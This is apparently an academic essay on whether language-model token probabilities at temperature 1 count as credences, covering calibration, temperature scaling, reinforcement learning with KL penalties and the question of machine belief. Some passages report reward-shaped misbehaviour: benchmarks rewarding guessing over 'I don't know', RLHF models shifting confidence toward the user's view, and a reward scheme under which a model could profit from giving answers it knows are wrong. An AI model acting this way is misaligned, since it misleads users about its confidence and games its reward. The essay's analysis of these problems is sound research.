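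The correction also depends on how often the forecaster turned out to be right, which she didn't know. In an extreme example from the oracle study, Torrielli and colleagues asked the Gemma-2-9B oracle to state its confidence from 0 to 100. It wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right on about 22% of the samples. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers to half of the samples, and on the other half this correction reduced the calibration error from 0.789 to 0.013. Since the oracle's reports hardly varied, the correction must have replaced nearly every "100" with something close to the oracle's overall success rate. The corrected reports are very well calibrated, but the 22% came from the researchers' answer key, so it would be strange to conclude that the oracle had been 22% confident all along.

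One temperature adds much less information than that, since it keeps the model's rankings and changes only how spread out the probabilities are, but the answer key still determines the amount of spread. Lamb and colleagues describe fitting a temperature as a light form of fine-tuning that "adjusts the model's beliefs" to a new domain. If that were literally true, the fitted probabilities would show what the model believes after the adjustment, and we would still need another way to learn what it believed before.

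### Defining credence by fit or by use

A defender can reply that the forecaster has a credence apart from her announcements only because we can also watch her bet and hear her explain herself. Interpretivists hold that to have a belief is to be best interpreted as having it, and they usually add that a good interpretation makes the subject as reasonable as the facts allow. If a model only answers questions, the logits and the record may be all there is to interpret. The fitted temperature would then give the most charitable reading, and the model would have no hidden credence that this reading could get wrong.

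This reply is coherent, but it implies that a model could never be overconfident in general, because fitting the temperature would correct any uniform overconfidence. The model could still be badly calibrated in places, as Qwen was on Natural Questions even at its fitted temperature. But the common finding that post-training makes models overconfident would become a finding that it changes the scale of their logits. We readily say that a person is too sure of nearly everything, so an interpretivist needs to explain why the same can't be true of a model. The credences would also still depend on the dataset, since the most charitable reading changes with the questions.

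Defining credence by its use is more promising, because use provides evidence beyond the record. For example, a company's software might send a question to a human expert whenever the corrected probability is below 0.8. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and the correction lowers it to 0.70, the whole system behaves as though it were 70% confident. But that credence would belong to the combination of model and correction, and the company could change it by refitting the temperature.

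The model's own choices are better evidence. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer, loses 4 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for "I don't know". To maximise its expected score, it should answer only when its credence is above 0.8. If it starts answering once the more probable of two options leads by L logits, that lead corresponds to a credence of 0.8, and the matching temperature is L / ln 4. A threshold of about 1.4 logits would give T = 1, and one of about 3.3 logits would give T = 2.36.

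This temperature is also fitted to data, but the data are the model's decisions rather than whether its answers are correct. The two fits can differ. If the model from the first example, which leads by 2 logits and is right 70% of the time, has a threshold of 1.4, it will answer every question and lose half a point on each, on average. Its choices would suggest a credence of 0.88, while the temperature fitted to the correctness of its answers would give 0.70, which would not show the overconfidence that made it lose points.

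## Does temperature 1 keep its standing after reinforcement learning?

The argument for T = 1 depends on log loss, which compares a model's probabilities with text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For maths and programming, it often comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Neither kind of score compares the probability of an answer with how often that answer is right.

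Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is the linear score that Gneiting and Raftery warned against. The expected score is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

The stationarity argument fails for the same reason. Once training under log loss has settled, rescaling the last layer's weights can't lower the loss, which singles out β = 1. When training maximizes reward instead, the slope of the average reward with respect to β is the covariance between an answer's reward and its logit. This is positive whenever the answers the model favours tend to get higher rewards. For example, if its favoured answer is right 70% of the time, scaling up the logits increases the average reward at every β.

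Rewards of this kind also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance.

### Staying close to the base model

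Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what this penalty does to the probabilities. Let π0(y) be the base model's probability for a whole answer y, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π0(y))

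The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to π0, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The number λ sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from the base model.

To find the best π, put both terms into one logarithm:

J(π) = −λ Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ))]

Let Z be the sum of π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers, and define

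π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Then J(π) equals λ ln Z minus λ times the KL divergence from π to π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof.

Suppose the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4, the reward is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and λ is 0.5. The weight of "Yes" is 0.6 × e² = 4.43, the weight of "No" is still 0.4, and the new probability of "Yes" is 4.43 / 4.83 = 0.92. If "No" had been rewarded instead, the probability of "Yes" would have fallen to 0.17. In either case, the model has learned nothing about the question's subject unless the reward tracked the truth. The reward has less effect when λ is larger. With "Yes" rewarded, the new probability of "Yes" would be 0.71 at λ = 2 and 0.99997 at λ = 0.1.

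Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. If several answers tie, any split among them earns the same amount, so the reward doesn't determine their proportions. Korbak and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward function has this optimum, so the collapse doesn't come from poor rewards or too little exploration. In practice, training usually stops before the collapse is complete. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point.

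### When could one temperature undo the training?

Sampling the optimum at temperature T gives each answer a weight of π0(y)^(1/T) × exp(r(y)/(λT)). This matches the base distribution only if, for each prompt, the reward is λ(T − 1) ln π0(y) plus a constant. The simplest case is a reward equal to the base model's own log-probability. Then π* is proportional to π0 raised to the power 1 + 1/λ, and sampling at T = 1 + 1/λ restores the base model exactly. With λ = 0.5, training would raise 0.6 to 0.77, and T = 3 would bring it back to 0.6. (For answers of several tokens, this requires tempering whole strings, which ordinary software doesn't do.)

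With other rewards, the required temperature generally differs between questions. In the first example, where "Yes" rose from 0.6 to 0.92, T = 5.9 returns it to 0.6. If the base probability had been 0.9, the same reward would have raised it to 0.985, and T = 1.9 would undo the change. If it had been 0.4, the reward would have raised it to 0.83, and no temperature could undo the change because training would have reversed the ranking of the answers.

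A reward for correctness is a more favourable case. Suppose the base model is calibrated and there are two possible answers. Among questions that the model can't tell apart, an answer's average reward is how often it is right, which is its base probability. The reward therefore rises with the base probability, though not in proportion to its logarithm. With λ = 0.5, the optimum looks like this:

| Base probability | After reward training | Temperature that restores it | Probability at T = 1.8 |
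| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.91 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.43 | 0.97 |

T = 1.8 brings every row to within two percentage points of the base model, though no single temperature is exactly right. This may partly explain why one temperature sometimes repairs a reward-trained model fairly well. The fit gets worse as λ shrinks.

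### The early evidence

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D with how often those options were right, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pre-trained model was close to perfectly calibrated, and the post-trained model was clearly worse. The text gives no calibration errors and doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training. On a different set of multiple-choice exams, the two versions were about equally accurate on average, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

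A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had tried to correct miscalibration with a single temperature. A model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated at T = 1, but setting T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. At that temperature, an answer that leads a single rival by 2 logits has a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.88. They called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that a temperature couldn't fix. Still, the same value worked on all three evaluations, whereas the fitted temperatures discussed earlier varied from one dataset to another.

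Results from later models were less encouraging. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023), GPT-4's stated probabilities still had an advantage over its output probabilities after a temperature was fitted to the latter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that RLHF models still used confident phrases more often than hedged ones at the maximum temperature. The reward is a likely cause. An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.0 and hedged ones −1.9. With λ = 1, a gap that size would multiply the odds of plain wording over hedged wording by about 360, whether or not the statement was true. If the base model had favoured the hedged wording by less than that, no temperature could make it the more likely one again.

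### Current models

More recent work shows that overconfidence is still common, but the effect of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five post-trained open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families on seven tasks. For classification, they used the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Average calibration errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, and confidence tended to be close to either 0 or 1.

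They then trained Qwen3-4B further on the same data in three ways: supervised training with log loss, DPO, and GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that beat the group's average. The last column of the table gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

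| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO made the ranking worse, although the abstract describes both as having "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model. The experiment shows that a final stage of training with log loss can restore good calibration at T = 1, which fits the earlier finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that supervised post-training harmed Mistral-7B's calibration much less than DPO did. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to a calibrated base model,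 because the starting model had already gone through GRPO.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did start from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it with a version of GRPO and no KL penalty to reason about questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. The other also had to state its confidence q, and its reward was

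1 if correct (otherwise 0) − (q − 1 if correct, or q − 0 if wrong)²

The second term is the Brier score. An answer with a chance p of being right gets its highest expected reward when q = p, and that reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Replacing the Brier score with log loss would not work here, although both are strictly proper. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would get an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would get 0. The model could therefore increase its reward by giving answers it knew to be wrong.

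| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error there | Calibration error on six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

These are errors in stated confidence. Rewarding only correctness made calibration worse on the other datasets but better on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose. In both cases the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model always stated nearly 100% confidence. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

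The same model's average probability for its answer tokens was almost as overconfident on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.36, but it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 72% of the time. Damani and colleagues say the model is overconfident because it usually commits to an answer while reasoning, so little is left to decide when it writes the final answer. That problem would exist at T = 1 however well the model was trained.

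The algorithm matters as well as the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained reasoning models to state the probability of uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, and rewarded them with the log-likelihood of what happened. The model had no answer to choose, so the problem with log loss didn't arise. The algorithms PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models, while GRPO produced very overconfident ones because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and so no longer optimises the average reward.

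Proper rewards can therefore produce calibration, but they apply to the number the model writes, not to the probability of writing that number. A model whose credence in an answer is 70% maximizes its expected reward by writing "70%" every time. If training fully succeeded, the stated number would be the same at every temperature, and the tokens "70%" would have a probability close to 1.

### Which training temperature?

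Keeling and Street's advice to sample at the training temperature assumes there is only one. When a model is trained in several stages, temperature can enter in at least two places. The training software may use one temperature to generate answers and another to compute the probabilities it adjusts.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question, using 30 of its own answers sampled at T = 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". Because the model was trained with log loss, its prediction is a well-motivated estimate of how often it answers correctly when sampled specifically at T = 1. If the model gave only one right answer and one wrong answer, each a single token, sampling at T = 0.5 would have raised the share of right answers from 67% to 80%, and the model would have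 learned to be more confident.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* gives an example of the second. It tests two methods for teaching models to produce random numbers, and in one of them the loss divides the logits by the temperature at which the model will later be sampled. If a model were trained this way for sampling at T = 0.7, its probabilities would match the target at that temperature but be too spread out at T = 1, even though its pre-training used T = 1.

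A reward stage can involve both the pre-training temperature and a different one. Suppose the software samples answers and computes the penalty at T = 0.5, while the reference distribution is still the base model at T = 1. In the example with λ = 0.5, training would then bring "Yes" to 0.92 at T = 0.5, but the same weights would give 0.77 at T = 1, the pre-training temperature. The rule suggested earlier, to use the temperature at which matching the real frequencies gives the lowest loss, doesn't decide between these readings. Pre-training has such a temperature, but its loss no longer controls the weights, and an ordinary reward stage has none.

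Confusingly, Korbak and colleagues also call their penalty coefficient (λ here) a temperature. Raising λ makes the reward matter less, so the probability of "Yes" moves back toward the base model's 0.6. Raising the sampling temperature instead moves it toward 0.5, whatever the base model predicted.

### What users can still change

The limits on temperature mentioned at the start also stop outsiders from testing these questions on many current assistants. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores requests to set the temperature, top-p or top-k. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library that forwards requests to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if the temperature or top-p differs from the default. Silently ignoring a setting is more harmful to research than returning an error, because someone who requested T = 0.5 might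 report the results as if they came from T = 0.5.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lets users set the temperature and see token probabilities only when they turn reasoning off. Researchers can therefore see the model's probabilities only when it answers immediately, and it may be much less accurate then than after reasoning. Open models such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3 have neither restriction, which is one reason most of the evidence comes from them.

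### Propensities to act, or signs of belief?

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a generative model, which should represent a whole range of possible texts, from a policy, which should choose the best action. On one view, reward training turns a generative model into a policy, and the post-trained model's probabilities are only propensities to act. If a right answer earns a dollar, someone should say "Yes" every time whether they are 60% or 90% confident of it, so how often they say it doesn't distinguish the two levels of confidence.

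The way post-trained models respond to context provides some evidence for this view. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes findings that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, and that RLHF can lead models to shift their confidence towards what the user believes. These tendencies are easy to understand as learned behaviour but make little sense as credences, since who proposed an answer usually has little to do with whether it is true.

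On the other view, the probabilities still carry information about belief, because reward training with a penalty doesn't erase the base distribution. Anyone who knew the reward and λ could divide out their effect. In the example, "Yes" has odds of 11.1 to 1 after training, and dividing by e² gives back the original 1.5 to 1. This calculation is seldom possible in practice, since developers rarely publish their reward functions and real training doesn't reach the exact optimum. But it shows that recovering the earlier probabilities usually requires knowing the reward, not choosing a temperature.

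Korbak and colleagues go further and describe the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the log-likelihood. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adopts the same reading. But this update is on the supposition that the model's text will score well, not on evidence about the world, so the new probabilities need not be better credences than the old ones. Suppose a calibrated base model gives "Paris" 0.6 and "Rome" 0.4, λ is 1, and the reward is the log of the chance that the answer is right. The optimum gives Paris 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. If we sampled the base model on many such questions and kept only the correct answers, 69% of them would be Paris. Paris is still right on only 60% of the questions, so using 0.69 as a credence would count the same evidence twice.

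The measurements support a weaker version of the second view. Qwen3-4B ranked right answers above wrong ones about 81% of the time, even after GRPO. The original post-trained version's confidence was also useful for deciding which answers to check. Xie and colleagues let it look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below 0.1. It did so on 25% of questions, and its accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, about half the gain from looking up documents every time.

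The original model's confidence was much less useful as a matter of degree. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence between those values. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A higher temperature would spread out the original model's confidences, but it can't change how they rank the answers, because only "Yes" and "No" are being compared. Supervised training did improve that ranking, from 0.829 to 0.908 on TriviaQA.

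The order of a reward-trained model's probabilities is often good evidence of what it is more or less sure of, but there is no special reason to treat their values at T = 1 as its credences. Xie and colleagues suggest separating the forecast from the choice of an answer. They would train models to stay calibrated, so that the distribution at T = 1 serves as the forecast, and lower the temperature when users want the best answer.

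## Are the probabilities about the world or about text?

Suppose T = 1 is the right temperature for a base model, and its probabilities at that temperature are the best forecasts it can make. These are probabilities of tokens, so we still need a bridge principle to turn them into credences in propositions. We also need some assurance that the resulting credences are about films, say, and not about what people write about films.

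### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street consider three principles, each meant to repair the one before. In all of them the researcher asks the model to affirm or deny a proposition X, with a prompt s such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", and looks at the probabilities of the next token. The simple principle sets the model's credence in X, cr(X), equal to the probability of "Yes":

cr(X) = p("Yes" | s)

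But the model could also affirm X with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and there is no reason to count only one of them. The additive principle counts them all:

cr(X) = A, where A is the total probability of every token that means "Yes"

Models also give some probability to tokens such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", which neither affirm nor deny anything. If D is the total probability of every token that means "No", A and D therefore add up to less than 1. The normalised principle removes the irrelevant tokens by dividing:

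cr(X) = A / (A + D)

Keeling and Street reject this too. The formula can ignore "triangle" because the word expresses no attitude to X, but it also ignores "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do express one.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that at T = 1 the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.50, "Probably" with 0.12, "Sure", "Absolutely" and "No" with 0.10 each, "Unsure" with 0.05 and "triangle" with 0.03.

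| Principle | Credence at T = 0.5 | Credence at T = 1 | Credence at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Additive | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Normalised | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

At T = 1, the credence ranges from 0.50 to 0.88 depending on the principle. Under the normalised principle, lowering T from 2 to 0.5 raises the credence only from 0.81 to 0.96. So in this example, the choice of principle affects the credence more than the choice of temperature does.

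A principle that included hedges would have to combine the probability of each word with the degree of confidence the word expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this. One could count "Yes" as 1, "Probably" as 0.75, "Unsure" as 0.5 and "No" as 0, and take the average, which gives 0.84 in the example. But this assigns a credence of 0.75 both to a model that always answers "Probably" and to one that answers "Yes" three times out of four and "No" the rest of the time, even though steady, mild confidence seems different from wavering between two flat assertions.

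The numbers would also have to match how the model uses the words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test of this, in which a model turns a number between 0 and 100 into a word or phrase, then turns that phrase back into a number in a separate query. If the two numbers differ widely, there is no single value to put into the average.

### Assent and dissent

Hofweber and colleagues defend a version of the normalised principle, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and define

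cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

Assent is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and dissent is the total for all the ways of saying no. The ratio leaves out evasions, such as a reply saying that an AI model cannot address the question.

It also leaves out hedges, and Hofweber and colleagues have a reason for this that Keeling and Street don't consider. A speaker should say "I am certain that p" only if her credence in p is very high. To check whether she has broken this norm, we need to measure her credence separately from her choice of words. If "I am certain" counted towards the credence, the check would be partly circular. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as two statements, p itself and a comment on the speaker's state of mind.

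This answers the charge that leaving out hedges is arbitrary, but it gives odd results when a model hedges most of the time. Suppose a model answers "Probably not" with probability 0.97, "Yes" with 0.02 and "No" with 0.01. The formula uses only the 3% of probability on "Yes" and "No", so it gives a credence of 0.67 in p, although the model nearly always answers that p is probably false. Hofweber and colleagues could say that the model's hedges don't match its credence. It seems more natural to say that the model doubts p and that the formula doesn't capture this doubt.

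They don't specify a temperature. Their definition relies on the model's "own assignment of probabilities to the next token", as if there were only one. But in the last row of the table, their formula gives 0.96, 0.88 or 0.81 for the same model and question, depending on the temperature. With longer replies, the temperature also changes how much each wording counts. T = 1 is the natural choice for completing their account, but justifying it requires an argument from outside that account.

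### The same question in other words

Keeling and Street also object that every principle of this kind starts from one prompt and favours it for no good reason. Models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the two questions mean the same thing.

Changing the temperature doesn't remove the disagreement between two wordings of a question. Suppose the logit for "Yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "No" with one wording and 1 higher with the other. Counting only these two tokens, the credences in "Yes" at T = 1 are 0.88 and 0.73. They converge only as T approaches 0, where every question with "Yes" ahead gets a credence of 1, or as T approaches infinity, where every such question gets 0.5.

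Negation causes a similar problem. If "Yes" leads by 2 logits when the researcher asks whether Fincher directed the film, and "No" leads by 1 when she asks whether he did not, the credences are 0.88 and 0.27, which add up to 1.15. If the two leads were equal, the credences would add up to 1 at every temperature; otherwise, they don't at any temperature. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave this requirement out of their definition and treat it as a norm that a model can violate. They borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce, who proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a better Brier score whatever the facts are. Here, lowering both credences by 0.075, to about 0.81 and 0.19, improves the score whether or not Fincher directed the film. This is a reason to want a better model, but changing the temperature won't remove the incoherence.

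One could average over many wordings. Keeling and Street mention this, but say it would need its own explanation of why the average should reveal a credence. Someone would also have to decide which wordings to include and how to weight them.

It may not be a fault in a text predictor that its probabilities depend on how a question is worded. People often write "Is it true that...?" before debunking a popular myth, so "No" may well follow that phrase more often than it follows a plain question. If so, a model that gave both wordings the same probabilities would be a worse predictor.

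### When most writers are wrong

An output probability fits one proposition exactly, that a certain token comes next. Keeling and Street accept that "credence" could be shorthand for an output probability if researchers attributed only credences about the next token. But researchers also attribute credences to models about film directors and chemistry. Even *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which explicitly converts token predictions into propositions, arrives at propositions about text, namely that a token is a valid continuation in its context.

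Suppose that 80% of the passages that answer the question "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" repeat the myth and say "Yes", that the rest say "No", and that nothing earlier in a passage shows which answer is coming. A base model minimizes its average log loss, at 0.50 nats, by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.80. If it gave "Yes" a probability of 0.01, which would be a sensible credence, its average loss would be 3.69 nats. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.80 however much neuroscience it has learned.

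Changing the temperature doesn't correct this. The probability of "Yes" is 0.94 at T = 0.5, and it stays above 0.5 at any higher temperature. Changing the prompt might have a much larger effect. If the question appeared in a neurology textbook, the best forecast for "Yes" might be 0.03. Both forecasts are right for their contexts, but the facts about the brain are the same in each, so they can't both be the model's credence about those facts.

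Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make the same point using the shape of the Earth. Drawing on a 2022 survey of American adults, they imagine a model that answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. These probabilities might represent the population well, but a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a 10% probability just because 10% of people believe in it. Text can also mislead when no one is mistaken. They cite a finding that language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

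Training might still favour the truth, since true answers agree with one another while mistakes vary. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every error the problem generator could have produced. A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

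When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a 59.0% share, while smaller models did not favor them. When the errors all came from one false rule for each type of problem, no model favored the correct solutions, whose share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shares below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. But when a different consistent rule corrupted only the first multiplication, the correct solutions had a 55.6% share.

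Popular myths resemble the consistent errors, because many writers repeat the same false answer. Even the 59% doesn't show that log loss rewards truth. Each problem's correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, so the loss on the training text would have been lowest at 50%, and the model fit that text slightly less well by favoring the correct solutions.

### What does "heads" at 0.5 mean?

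The difference is easy to measure with coins because we know the right credence. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a chat model from DeepSeek to make ten kinds of random choice and reply only with the result. They used the default sampling settings and recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer, averaged over five responses. The table shows four of the choices, with prompts that asked for fairness or randomness.

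| Task | Chance of any one result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Play rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Pick a card | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Both models answered "heads" every time they flipped a coin and "4" every time they rolled a die, though in separate conversations both could state the correct odds. GPT-4.1's probability of 0.999 for "heads" is better explained as the probability of *writing* "heads" than as a credence that the coin will land heads. If it were a credence, GPT-4.1 would be almost certain how a fair coin will land while also putting the chance at one half. A person asked to imagine a coin toss might likewise say "heads" every time without thinking the coin biased. Changing the temperature doesn't solve this problem either, since it would take T = 17 to lower 0.999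 to 0.6 and an infinite temperature to reach 0.5.

Even if a base model, which might be expected to do better than these post-trained models, gave "heads" exactly 0.5 after "I flipped a coin and it landed on", that wouldn't show that it had a credence about the coin. 0.5 is the right forecast of the text if half of the people who write such sentences report heads. If storytellers liked heads and reported it 65% of the time, the right forecast would be 0.65 for the same fair coin. Wagner and Abend note that predictions of text match the chances of events only if the text consists of faithful reports.

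A better test describes a chance that is unlikely to appear in the model's training data. Toney-Wails and Wails cite an experiment by Lovering and colleagues in which the prompt describes someone reaching blindly into a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles, and the model completes the sentence with a colour. The chance of red is about 0.15. Lovering and colleagues tested models from four families and found that their probabilities weren't calibrated to the chances described in the text.

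Wagner and Abend argue that the overconfidence researchers find in post-trained models is not a failure of calibration, because a model that aims to be accurate should always give its best guess. On their view, the probability that a model gives an answer was never meant to match the probability that the answer is correct. They recommend asking models to state probabilities explicitly, though they accept that current models often do this badly.

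### Must a belief aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues have a deeper reason to doubt that base models have credences, which is that they think these models lack beliefs. They argue that a belief has to be a particular kind of internal state, and that carrying information isn't enough. We can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, for example, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. Similarly, a model's ability to name the capital of France doesn't show that it knows what the capital is, which would imply that it has a belief about it.

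They grant that a base model's internal states may represent the world, but argue that none of these states is a belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but this isn't so for every kind of representation. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents something false, and there is nothing wrong with her imagining. In their view, a base model's internal states are there to help it assign the right probabilities to the next token, so a state that does this well is not defective, even if it is false.

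Hofweber and colleagues argue that even if a model predicts text by building an accurate picture of the world, the accuracy is only a means of predicting text. If a false but simpler picture predicted the text better, a model that used it would be doing exactly what it was supposed to do.

They think that, besides post-training for truthfulness, a camera connecting a model to its surroundings or training on text that developers had selected for being true could give the model's internal states truth as a goal and so turn them into beliefs. Text that was true only by luck wouldn't be enough. They admit that human feedback may tie a model only to what the raters believe, but compare this to the old question of whether perception puts people in touch with the world or only with appearances.

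On this account, belief is more plausible in a model rewarded for truthfulness than in a base model, but the argument for reading credences at T = 1 is much stronger for the base model.

If developers train a model with ordinary log loss on text selected for being true, predicting the text can amount to predicting the truth. If every training answer about the 10% myth is "No", the probability of "Yes" falls towards 0. And if the model can't distinguish between certain questions, and "Yes" is the true answer to 70% of them, its best forecast for "Yes" is 0.70, which is both how often "Yes" appears in the text and how often it is true. Xie and colleagues' supervised training of Qwen3-4B was roughly of this kind, and it restored good calibration at T = 1. But developers usually follow supervised training with reward-based training, and the approach works only as far as the people who select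 the text can recognise the truth.

### Does predicting text require a view of the world?

Others argue that training on text doesn't rule out belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that "predicting the next token" covers many tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. A model could learn to reason in order to predict such text, so the fact that it predicts text doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. Similarly, explaining human behaviour in terms of neurons doesn't show that people have no beliefs.

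Grzankowski and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots and defend only a modest view. On some plausible accounts, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role, and having one doesn't require consciousness. If a model has such states, they think we may say it has beliefs in that limited sense. They also argue that anyone who says a mind must have a certain causal history has to show that this history is necessary.

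That challenge applies to Hofweber and colleagues. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet few people conclude that humans have no beliefs. If someone replies that true beliefs helped our ancestors survive, a defender of base models can say that true representations help to predict text. So it is hard to exclude base models on these grounds without a more exact account of how a state comes to have truth as its standard, which Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge they don't have.

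But even if a base model has beliefs about the world, its output probabilities may not be those beliefs. Suppose a model has credence c that a claim is true. It also expects that a share m of writers will repeat the claim whatever the facts are, while the rest will report the truth. Its best forecast that the next writer says "Yes" is

P = m + (1 − m) × c

If m is 0.8, a credence c of 0.01 gives "Yes" a probability P of 0.80, a credence of 0.50 gives 0.90, and a credence of 0.99 gives 0.998. The model's credence in the claim could therefore be near zero while "Yes" still gets a probability of about 0.80. A more accurate model of the world and its writers would improve the forecast of the text, but it wouldn't bring P closer to c.

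We could recover the credence from this formula, as c = (P − m) / (1 − m), but only if we knew m and read P at the training temperature, T = 1. At T = 0.5, a P of 0.802 becomes 0.943, and the formula would give a credence of 0.71 instead of 0.01. So the training temperature matters even on this view, although it isn't enough on its own to find the credence.

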